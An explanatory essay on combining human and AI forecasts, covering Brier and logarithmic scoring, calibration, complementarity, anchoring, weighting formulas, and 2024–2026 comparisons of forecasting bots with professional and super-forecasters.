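# Combining human and AI forecasts while keeping human judgement in charge

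## What hybrid forecasting is and how forecasts are scored

A hybrid forecast is any forecast that draws on both human judgement and the output of a statistical model or an AI system. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical question from a US government competition held in 2019: what will gasoline cost in the Nairobi market in November? A model can extrapolate from years of past prices, while a person may have read that a fuel tax is about to change.

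A forecast is a stated probability or quantity for an event whose outcome will later be known, so it can be scored. Foresight is a looser term for structured work on several possible futures, such as a set of scenarios for a city in 2050, and it usually has no single outcome to score against. Not everyone makes this distinction. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) uses "strategic foresight" for predicting which new businesses will succeed, which is forecasting under these definitions.

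### Where forecasts come from

Forecasts come from people, from statistical models and, since about 2023, from language models.

People can use any kind of evidence, including rumours and partly relevant precedents, and can forecast events that have no historical record. But they are slow, overconfident and easily overwhelmed by hundreds of questions. Statistical models need data. The simplest repeats the last observed value, while others extend the trend and seasonal pattern of a single series or predict one variable from several others. These models treat every case consistently and take little effort to rerun, but they do badly on rare events and when conditions have changed since the data were collected. In the 2019 competition, Benjamin and colleagues could clearly tie only about 45% of the questions to a single data series.

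A language model is an AI system trained on text, and a forecasting bot is a language model with search tools and instructions for producing probabilities. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that these systems were attractive because they could attempt questions about discrete events that time-series models cannot handle directly. Previously, only human forecasters attempted such questions.

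### From clinical prediction to language models

The debate over whether people or formulas predict better is much older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a practitioner weighs up a case mentally, with statistical prediction, in which a rule combines the facts. The rule generally did as well or better. Later reviews agreed, though the margin was modest. Grove and colleagues, surveying psychology, medicine, forensics and finance in 2000, put it at about an eighth of a standard deviation. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, note that the gap varied with the type of prediction and the information available, and conclude from the wider literature that neither method is always better. Many people resisted the formulas anyway. Mellers, Lu and McCoy review that resistance in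 *Predicting the future with humans and AI* and suggest that hybrids may meet less of it than algorithms alone. If this hypothesis is right, part of the reason to include people is acceptance rather than accuracy.

Modern hybrid forecasting grew out of tournaments such as Aggregative Contingent Estimation, a programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had crowds of people put probabilities on geopolitical questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators used such tournaments to identify superforecasters, people whose forecasts were consistently among the most accurate. IARPA's next programme tested whether machine forecasts could improve on a crowd. According to the agency's own summary, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, the research ended in May 2020 and improved accuracy by 10 percent over a human-only baseline. *Coordination as an Architectural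 Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-4 alone did worse than human experts in a 2023 test, but that in 2024 a combination of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people. Paleka and colleagues question how far such comparisons can be trusted, because tests on past questions can leak the answers.

### The Brier score

Most of these claims about accuracy rely on the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

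| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who always says 0.5 therefore scores exactly 0.25, which is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily. Raising a forecast from 0.8 to 0.95 improves the score by less than 0.04 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.26 if it does not.

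The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p but states q should expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25, which is no better than answering 50%. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The property holds for people who want a good average score, but a prize for first place gives them a different aim. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2022 contest winner who admitted to choosing his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

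The second term, p(1 − p), makes scores hard to compare across different sets of questions. It is the average score of a forecaster who knows only the true odds, which is 0.25 for a coin toss but 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 questions, half of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly and guesses on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who has no special insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.1, and looks clearly better. So the difference between a score of 0.1 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another may come only from the questions. Benjamin and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the scores within each question before comparing groups of people.

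Papers also report Brier scores on different scales. Some multiply the score by 100, so that 0.25 appears as 25. Others use Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", and runs from 0 to 2. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition used a version on that wider scale, where an even split scores 0.5 on a question with two answers and 0.8 on a question with five. It also averaged scores over every day a question was open. Each forecast stood until the person revised it, so a good forecast helped more if it was made early.

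### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who says 70% on a hundred occasions is well calibrated at 70% if about seventy of the events occur. Calibration is useful to anyone who has to act on the forecasts, but a forecaster who knows little can easily be well calibrated.

Paleka and colleagues use a papal conclave to show that a better-calibrated forecast can be less informative. Two forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. The first gives every cardinal 1%. Exactly one in a hundred is elected, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless. The second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five wins, a rate of 20% rather than the predicted 10%, so this forecast is worse calibrated but far more informative. The Brier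 score, for which lower is better, ranks them correctly, with about 0.0085 for the second forecaster and 0.0099 for the first.

Forecasts also need resolution, the degree to which they separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. In a June 2026 panel discussion reported in Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Tetlock named calibration and resolution as the two properties of good forecasting. The Brier score reflects both, so a claim that a system is "better calibrated" does not by itself show that it forecasts better overall. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that a lower expected calibration error, the usual summary measure of calibration, does not imply a lower Brier score.

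### Complementarity

A combination shows complementarity when it is more accurate than either the people or the machine alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, called this complementary performance.

An invented example shows how a combined forecast can score better than either forecast alone. Suppose there are two possible events, and only the first happens. A person gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, for an average score of 0.13. A machine's forecasts are 0.5 and 0.1, which also average 0.13. Taking the midpoints, 0.7 and 0.3, improves the average score to 0.09. Averaging helps here because each forecaster was informed about the event the other was unsure of. If both had been unsure about the same event, it would have gained nothing.

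Beating the better of the person and the AI working alone is a demanding standard, and many studies never test it because they compare assisted people only with unassisted people. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report both comparisons in a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. The 2026 analysis covers many tasks besides forecasting, only 171 of its 1,955 measured effects include the AI working alone, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with fairly light human checks. Even so, evidence that AI helped the forecasters doesn't show that the forecasters improved on the AI,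 and it is much easier to find.

The opposite mistake is to discard a source because it is the weaker one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, imagine a prediction market that gives an interest-rate cut 70% while a language model says 55%. Whether the model should replace the market depends on which of them is more accurate. Whether it should move the market's number depends on something else. Write g for the existing forecast, f for the model's and y for the outcome, and let the adjusted forecast be g + λ(f − g). With λ at 0.2, the 70% becomes 67%. The best choice of λ reduces the average Brier score by

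(E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²]

where E stands for an average over many questions. The numerator is zero only if the model's disagreements have no relation, on average, to the existing forecast's errors. If the market tends to run too high on the questions where the model is lower, the model is worth listening to, however poor its own record.

Tiwari and colleagues tested four language models on 4,974 questions. After calibration, the best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Adding the models to those forecasts, with weights learned from past questions, still improved them by 3.35%. The models were open-weight, had no search tools and answered questions about the past, so the gain may differ for current systems.

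### What the machine does and what people do

Accuracy is one way to describe a hybrid. Another is by who does what. Pescetelli (2021), in *A Brief Taxonomy of Hybrid Intelligence*, sorts hybrids by the part that the algorithm plays:

- As an assistant it finds, filters or displays information, like a search engine, and produces no forecast.
- As a peer it forecasts the same questions that people do.
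- As a facilitator it works from a model of human behaviour and corrects for known biases.
- As a system-level operator it manages the whole arrangement, for instance by deciding which questions go to people and which to machines.

Pescetelli treats these categories as fuzzy, and one system can fit several. SAGE, the system Benjamin and colleagues built for the competition, fits all four. It charted past data, made forecasts from it, adjusted human forecasts for overconfidence, and steered people towards questions with too few answers.

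The taxonomy describes the people in much less detail. Its other axis runs from one individual to a connected group, but it does not distinguish between the jobs people do, of which there are at least six.

- Someone chooses the question, including the deadline and the source that will settle the answer.
- Someone forecasts, by putting a number on it.
- Someone advises, by supplying evidence or reasons that another person or a model then uses.
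- Someone breaks ties when the forecasts disagree.
- Someone edits the machine's number before anyone uses it, which is called an override.
- Someone owns the decision that follows, and answers for it.

One person may do all of these, or six people may do one each.

*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review in the journal *Decision Analysis*, takes a third approach and assesses the literature against the principles of collectivity, superior results and continuous learning. These match an earlier definition of hybrid intelligence in *The future of human-AI collaboration* (2021), which requires that people and machines achieve together what neither could achieve separately, and that they keep learning from each other. These are fine as goals, but using them as a definition would exclude any combination that turned out less accurate than the machine alone, which would hide the failures. It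 is safer to call a forecast hybrid if people and machines both contributed to it, and then to test for complementarity, meaning whether they did better together than either would have done alone.

### Three meanings of "keeping human judgement central"

None of these schemes determines who is in charge. People who want human judgement to stay central may want a person to approve the result before anyone acts on it, a person's estimate to count towards the result, or a person to be able to dispute the result and get it changed.

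Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told the Harvard panel that she was content for predictive tools to take her up to the point of decision, but wanted "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before anyone carried the decision out. That requirement could be met whether or not people had any part in the prediction.

SAGE had the second of these but little of the others. Its 547 participants supplied tens of thousands of forecasts, which had significant weight in the pooled forecast. An algorithm computed that pooled forecast in real time, without a person's approval. Each question page had a comments thread and a link for reporting a problem with the question. But a participant who thought the pooled number was wrong could only argue in the comments or enter another forecast, to be weighted by the formula.

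The human share of the weight also varied with the number of people forecasting. On questions with a data series, the best-performing version gave the machine forecast the same weight as eight people of average skill. Ignoring the adjustments for skill and recency, 72 such people would hold 90% of the total weight, while two would hold 20%.

Two other arrangements could also be advertised as keeping a human in the loop. In the first, there are no participants. The model produces the number and an official signs each forecast before release, so a person approves every result but human estimates carry no weight. In the second, there is no official either, but outsiders have a right to have any forecast reopened and corrected when they show that it is based on bad data. People then have only the power to dispute forecasts.

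## Choosing between people, machines and a combination

By late 2026 the best teams of forecasting bots were about as accurate as a team of professional human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. They had been clearly worse in mid-2025, so advice from that time to leave forecasting to skilled people is out of date. But these results alone don't justify switching to a bot, because most bots are much worse than the best ones, and contests between bots and people rarely test a combination of the two.

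### Professional forecasters against bots

The most careful comparison is FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. It tests AI on a leaderboard, where every major model gets the same prompt, and in tournaments, where outside developers enter their own bots (Metaculus, 2026). The human forecasters include "Pros", who have strong records and are selected by Metaculus.

In the Spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, and compared the two teams' pooled forecasts. Picking the bots on separate questions matters because the top ten of 173 on any set of questions will have had some luck, which would otherwise count in their favour against the Pros.

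Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score, which depends on the probability that each gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the bot team's probability for the actual outcome and h is the Pros'. If the bots said 70%, the Pros said 80% and the event happened, the score is about −13. Zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the Pros did better. If every question were of this kind, an average of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did.

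This logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes even more than the Brier score does. If a team gives 1% to an event that then happens, it scores 230 points less than a team that gave it 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the team that gave 1% scores higher by less than 10 points.

The table shows the bot team's average in each season. The intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the newest score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

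| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 (worked out from the p-value) |

The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so luck probably doesn't explain it, although the questions also changed. The difference between Spring and Summer could easily be noise (p = 0.784). Progress was still fast, given that in February 2026 Metaculus projected that AI would not overtake the Pros until mid-2027.

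Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the Summer result, meaning that if the two teams were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 94% of the time. It does not mean the teams are 93.5% likely to be equally accurate. The interval is consistent with either team being ahead by six points, and the Summer result is less precise than the Spring one.

In Spring the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which the averages don't show. The bots did worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on numerical ones (+3.47), but Metaculus advises against giving this difference much credence because there were only 21 numerical questions.

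The parity holds only for the best bots. When Wilson pooled all 274 Summer entries, the score was −12.08, about the same as the top ten's in 2024. In Spring, Metaculus entered bots it had built by giving standard models a simple prompt and a news service, and none of them finished in the top ten. An organisation that types its question into a general-purpose chatbot may not get the accuracy of the winning systems.

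The comparison between people and bots comes out differently for individuals than for teams. In Summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine of ten in Spring. The best Spring bot, competing alone, scored −4.51 against the Pro team, so bots seem to need pooling to match the team. Metaculus warns that luck can have more influence on a ranking of many individuals. Still, leaving cost aside, anyone choosing between one outstanding human forecaster and one outstanding bot in 2026 had some reason to prefer the person, though few organisations employ a forecaster that good.

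### Winning a cup, matching a benchmark

On 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, one man in Texas built the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups with more than $15m in funding between them.

This is weaker evidence than FutureEval's narrow defeats, though it sounds like a stronger result. The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and they enter for a share of a $5,000 prize. A Cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck plays a large part in who comes first. The scoring also rewards whoever is closest for longest. A bot can recheck all fifty questions every day, while a person with a job may let a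 forecast go stale. FutureEval instead uses "spot" scores, which count the forecast standing at one moment. The bot's persistence is an advantage for an organisation that needs its forecasts kept up to date, but it is not the same as better judgement.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Robert de Neufville is a forecaster who has worked with the AI company Preseen, so he might have been expected to promote them.

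A bot's forecasting can look strong or weak depending on which people it is compared with. In the Spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3%. But many entrants answer only a few questions. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks the bot against only the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and there it is still 33rd, which is below the middle.

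ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. Its dataset questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices and conflict statistics, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

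Here too, the statistical evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The Institute could not rule out equal accuracy, with a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, which is presumably why the title includes the word "likely".

The bigger problem is with the human forecasts, which the Institute last collected from superforecasters in 2024. The newer AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Institute itself says that this becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions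 in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, but this complaint seems fair. Its other argument, that Metaculus's Pros lead in every season "by a large margin", stopped being true with the Spring 2026 results.

Market questions raise a different doubt, because ForecastBench shows the systems the current market price, and a system could rank well mainly by staying close to it. Good Judgment points to the Institute's earlier finding that forecasts from the language model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the leaderboard, found that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than the price they had been shown and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that ranked well this way would be of little use to a hospital or ministry whose questions have no market price.

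I would therefore put most weight on the matched comparison.

 FutureEval sets current bots against current professionals on identical questions, and neither the Cup nor ForecastBench does all of that.

### Do people still lead on long-range questions?

All of these contests are short. FutureEval's Spring questions resolved between January and May, the Cup lasts four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far mostly have the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that look years ahead. He may be right, but nobody has tested the claim rigorously, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

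The available evidence covers only people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks and some nearer events. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. This is some guide to which people to ask, but it doesn't show whether a machine would have done better.

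*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with the shortcut of testing today's models on the past, for instance by asking them to forecast 2026 from what people knew in 2021. The search tool may return material written after the forecast's supposed date, or the model may have learned the outcome in training. Filtering the search results fixes only the first problem, and the longer the forecast horizon, the harder it is to find a capable model that wasn't trained on the outcome.

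The evidence for a human lead is slightly better on conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The same article reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year, so combining their forecasts can't correct that error.

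An organisation may have good reasons to leave its five-year questions to people, but people don't yet have a measured advantage in accuracy on such questions.

### What to expect from a combination

The contests mostly rank people against machines, but De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so some "human" scores are partly hybrid. The best general starting point on whether combining helps is still the 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which covered 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

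That average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine when they shouldn't.

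The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost accuracy when the task was to decide between options, which is much closer to forecasting than creative work is. They did relatively better when the task was to create something, such as text or images, but the review included few experiments of that kind.

Two features of the experiments limit how far the review's findings apply to current forecasting. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI systems were narrow classifiers, unlike a 2026 forecasting bot. And in nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final choice. The review therefore gives reason for caution about that arrangement, but provides much less evidence about formulas that combine forecasts made separately. With such a formula, even a less accurate source can help. The AIA Forecaster, a bot, was less accurate than a prediction market,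 but averaging its forecasts with the market's gave better forecasts than the market alone.

Newer AI does not seem to have removed the problem, since the same researchers also found a shortfall in their 2026 analysis of generative AI. The venture tournament that Smelser described, by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), is closer to forecasting. People and language models ranked 30 technology ventures by expected success while the ventures were still raising money on Kickstarter, so nobody could know the results. The rankings by 346 experienced managers and three trained investors had correlations of between 0.04 and 0.45 with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The best model reached 0.74, and neither pooled crowds nor mixtures of people and models beat it.

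This fits the 2024 pattern, in which adding people to a much stronger machine doesn't help. But the sample was only 30 ventures, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, rather than the 0.74 measured. The best model was also identified after the results were known, and an organisation would have had to choose it in advance. The managers were recruited online and may not forecast as well as Metaculus Pros.

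These results suggest that ordinary staff should be wary of revising a strong bot's forecasts, and that strong forecasters can probably gain from seeing a weaker bot's forecasts. When people and bots forecast about equally well, as the Pros and the top bots now do, the research gives little guidance.

### Testing the choice on the organisation's own questions

An organisation's staff are not the Pros, its bot may not be among the top ten, and its questions are not Metaculus's. The only way to find out which source is better for its purposes is to score them on its own questions:

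1. Choose questions of the kind that its decisions depend on, over the usual range of topics and deadlines. Fifty questions about one election are closer to one question than to fifty.
2. Collect forecasts from each source at the same time, before either has seen the other's. Where there is a data series, include a simple statistical model. Xu and colleagues describe these as strong, cheap baselines, and cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.
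3. Use old questions only where the answers can't have leaked. Archived human forecasts are fine. A language model needs questions that resolved after its training data end, with news from before the forecast date. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, collected the news for 130 questions on the day each one opened. Running the model live is safer still.
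4. When a first batch has resolved, identify the better source and fix a rule for the combination, such as the midpoint.
5. On a second batch, compare the combination with the better source, not just with the staff alone.

Most such tests will fail because they have too few questions. The uncertainty in an average gap is the spread of the gap across questions divided by the square root of the number of questions. FutureEval's intervals imply a spread of about 18 points in Spring 2026, when the two teams mostly gave similar forecasts, and about 42 in Q2 2025, when their forecasts were less similar. The table shows the resulting margins of error on the same scale, where 5 points is about the difference between giving the true outcome 76% and giving it 80%.

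| Questions | Margin of error, sources mostly agree | Margin of error, sources often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±7.5 | ±17 |
| 50 | ±5.2 | ±12 |
| 100 | ±3.6 | ±8.3 |
| 400 | ±1.8 | ±4.1 |

A comparison over 25 questions could easily miss even a gap as large as the one between bots and Pros in late 2024. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap requires about 100 questions if the sources mostly agree and about 550 if they often disagree. Lu cites a calculation in which a somewhat noisy forecaster beats a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions.

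Testing the combination is harder because its gain over the better source is usually small. The average of the two forecasts differs from each by about half as much as they differ from each other, which cuts the spread to perhaps 9 points. Detecting a 1-point gain would still take more than 600 questions, or more than 15 years for a team that resolves 40 a year.

Such a team can still use the test to catch a very bad source. For anything else it has to rely on the published evidence and on cost. The Hindustan Times puts a forecast from human superforecasters at more than $10,000 and a week's wait, against a few dollars and ten minutes for one from the AI company FutureSearch. If a small test can't separate the two, the cheaper source is a sensible default for routine questions, and the organisation can save its people's time for questions where a mistake would do serious harm.

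## Collecting forecasts separately and combining them by formula

An organisation with a team of forecasters and a bot can let the team see the bot's forecast before finalising its own. Or it can collect the two forecasts separately and combine them by formula, for instance by taking the midpoint. The formula takes almost no effort to run and treats every question alike. But it improves accuracy only if the two forecasts contain different information, and letting either side see the other's number too early can remove much of that difference.

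### Why the order matters

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a bot forecasts 80%, and an analyst who would have said 50% on her own sees that forecast first and says 72%. The average is then 76%, whereas separate forecasts would have averaged 65%. The 76% leaves out most of what the analyst knew, even though it appears to combine two sources.

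Anchoring also stops errors from cancelling. Suppose each person's estimate of next month's fuel price typically misses by 20 cents. If their errors are unrelated, the average of 100 estimates typically misses by only 2 cents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average misses by about 10 cents, which is no better than the average of four independent estimates. Adding another thousand people would barely help, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

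The squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the average. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) builds on this relation. If two forecasters say 0.8 and 0.4 and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.20, their squared distance from the midpoint is 0.04, and the midpoint's squared error is 0.16. If the second forecaster copies the first, the distance is zero and averaging gains nothing. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, because adding a random number would also increase the distance but would usually increase the average squared error by more. On questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, the best mix of five forecasts per question came from four different models rather than five runs of one model.

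### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In a typical experiment, some participants see the AI's recommendation along with the question. Others answer first, then see the recommendation and may revise. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises several such studies. Anchoring was more common when the recommendation came first, and answering first helped reduce reliance on wrong recommendations. One of the studies found no significant difference in accuracy, although people who answered first were 65% more likely to revise. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which answering first did produce more accurate decisions.

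*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests why the results are mixed. People can lose accuracy by relying on the AI too much or too little overall, or by failing to tell in which cases it is likely to do better than they would. In the experiment it analyses, predicting first reduced the loss from the wrong level of reliance but slightly increased the loss from misjudging individual cases. So predicting first seems to keep people from relying on the AI too much, but does not seem to help them recognise when it is right.

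People who answer first can still learn from the AI afterwards. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions, saw the opinions of three or five AIs and then predicted again. Their second predictions were more accurate in most cases, though a near-even split among five AIs undermined the benefit.

An organisation that pools by formula should use the first answer. The revised answer already contains some of the bot's forecast, so averaging it with the bot's counts that forecast twice. Recording both answers is still useful, because the difference between them shows how far people move when they see the bot's forecast.

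Some evidence favours keeping human and AI judgements separate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements across ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. In one, people received AI advice. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and another person broke any tie. The separate arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

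Part of that gain may come from the additional person, whom the arrangement needed in 22% to 49% of cases. The researchers also simulated the arrangement by pairing existing answers, and the tasks were classifications rather than forecasts of events. Still, they found that people often rejected correct advice, which is almost the opposite of copying the AI. When advised people had disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time.

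*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) similarly found that workers in one experiment gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would have, even though AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. A formula with weights learned from past results avoids both this underweighting and the copying. The formula still needs to allow for overlapping evidence, because the paper argues that the value of AI help depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has.

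### When a whole crowd consults the same AI

Collecting forecasts separately helps less if every forecaster has asked the same chatbot beforehand. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) treats this as a new kind of social influence, because many people can consult one authoritative source in private. A hundred forecasters who never see each other's answers may still share most of their errors, and the organiser would see only a hundred separate submissions.

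In *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and Hechtli, 2024), 28 researchers described how these models might affect groups' ability to solve problems together. They saw benefits, such as translation and summaries that let more people take part. Their concern, according to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, was that the models learn from online text in which minority views may be scarce, and so can create a false sense of agreement. The article lists ways of avoiding homogenised knowledge among its open questions, so it is better read as a warning than as a measurement. In a later review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue more firmly that people's language and reasoning converge as they rely on the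 same models, but this does not show that their probability estimates converge.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect on errors. Committees of human raters answered questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. With one form of assistance, a ranked list of candidate answers, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% against 62.5% without help. But on the questions the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which the overall score hid because accuracy on the other questions rose by 7.3 points. The comparison was observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the fall.

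The best evidence on the other side comes from cancer diagnosis. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), AI help during the task made people's remaining errors more varied. A score for how many errors people had in common was 47.1 without AI and 25.7 with it. Majority voting then helped the group with AI more, raising its accuracy from 75.5% to 82.6%, compared with 67.8% to 70.5% in the group without AI.

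These results are compatible because a shared AI prevents some mistakes that many people would otherwise make, but also spreads its own. If people tend to misread the same images and the AI reads those images well, people who use it will have fewer errors in common. The danger is greatest where the AI is wrong and people can't easily notice, as with many forecasting questions, where nobody can check the answer until the event. A narrower spread of estimates is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm, because estimates also converge when everyone has learned something true.

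A practical rule is to ask each person for a number before they use AI, record which model they use afterwards, and encourage people to use different models. This is more practical than banning AI, which would be hard to enforce and would deprive forecasters of a useful research tool. Exchanging views can also help forecasters if they start out different from one another. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), language models forecast better after reviewing each other's forecasts when the group had three different models, but not when it had three copies of the same model.

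### How much weight the model should get

Once both forecasts are recorded, the organisation has to decide how much weight to give the model's forecast when adjusting the human one. The best weight follows from Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji's condition for a useful combination, which also gave the size of the possible gain.

As before, g is the existing forecast (from a crowd, say), f the model's and y the outcome. Write d = f − g for the disagreement and e = g − y for the crowd's error. If the model gets weight λ, the combined forecast has an error of e + λd. Over many questions, its average Brier score is

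E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

The first term on the right is the crowd's own score. The last term is the cost of moving the forecast about, and it is positive for any weight other than zero. So the model can help only through the middle term, which depends on whether its disagreements line up with the crowd's errors. The total is lowest at

λ* = −E[de] / E[d²]

and the improvement over the crowd alone is then the one given earlier, E[de]² / E[d²].

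The best weight on the model is positive if its forecasts tend to be below the crowd's when the crowd is too high and above them when the crowd is too low. If the model tends to differ from the crowd in the wrong direction, the best weight is negative, and the formula moves the forecast away from the model. About a fifth of the weights that Tiwari and colleagues fitted were negative, partly because they were combining several models at once.

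The combination lowers the crowd's Brier score by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between d and e (with both measured from zero rather than from their averages). Large gains are therefore hard to get, since a correlation of 0.2 lowers the score by only 4%.

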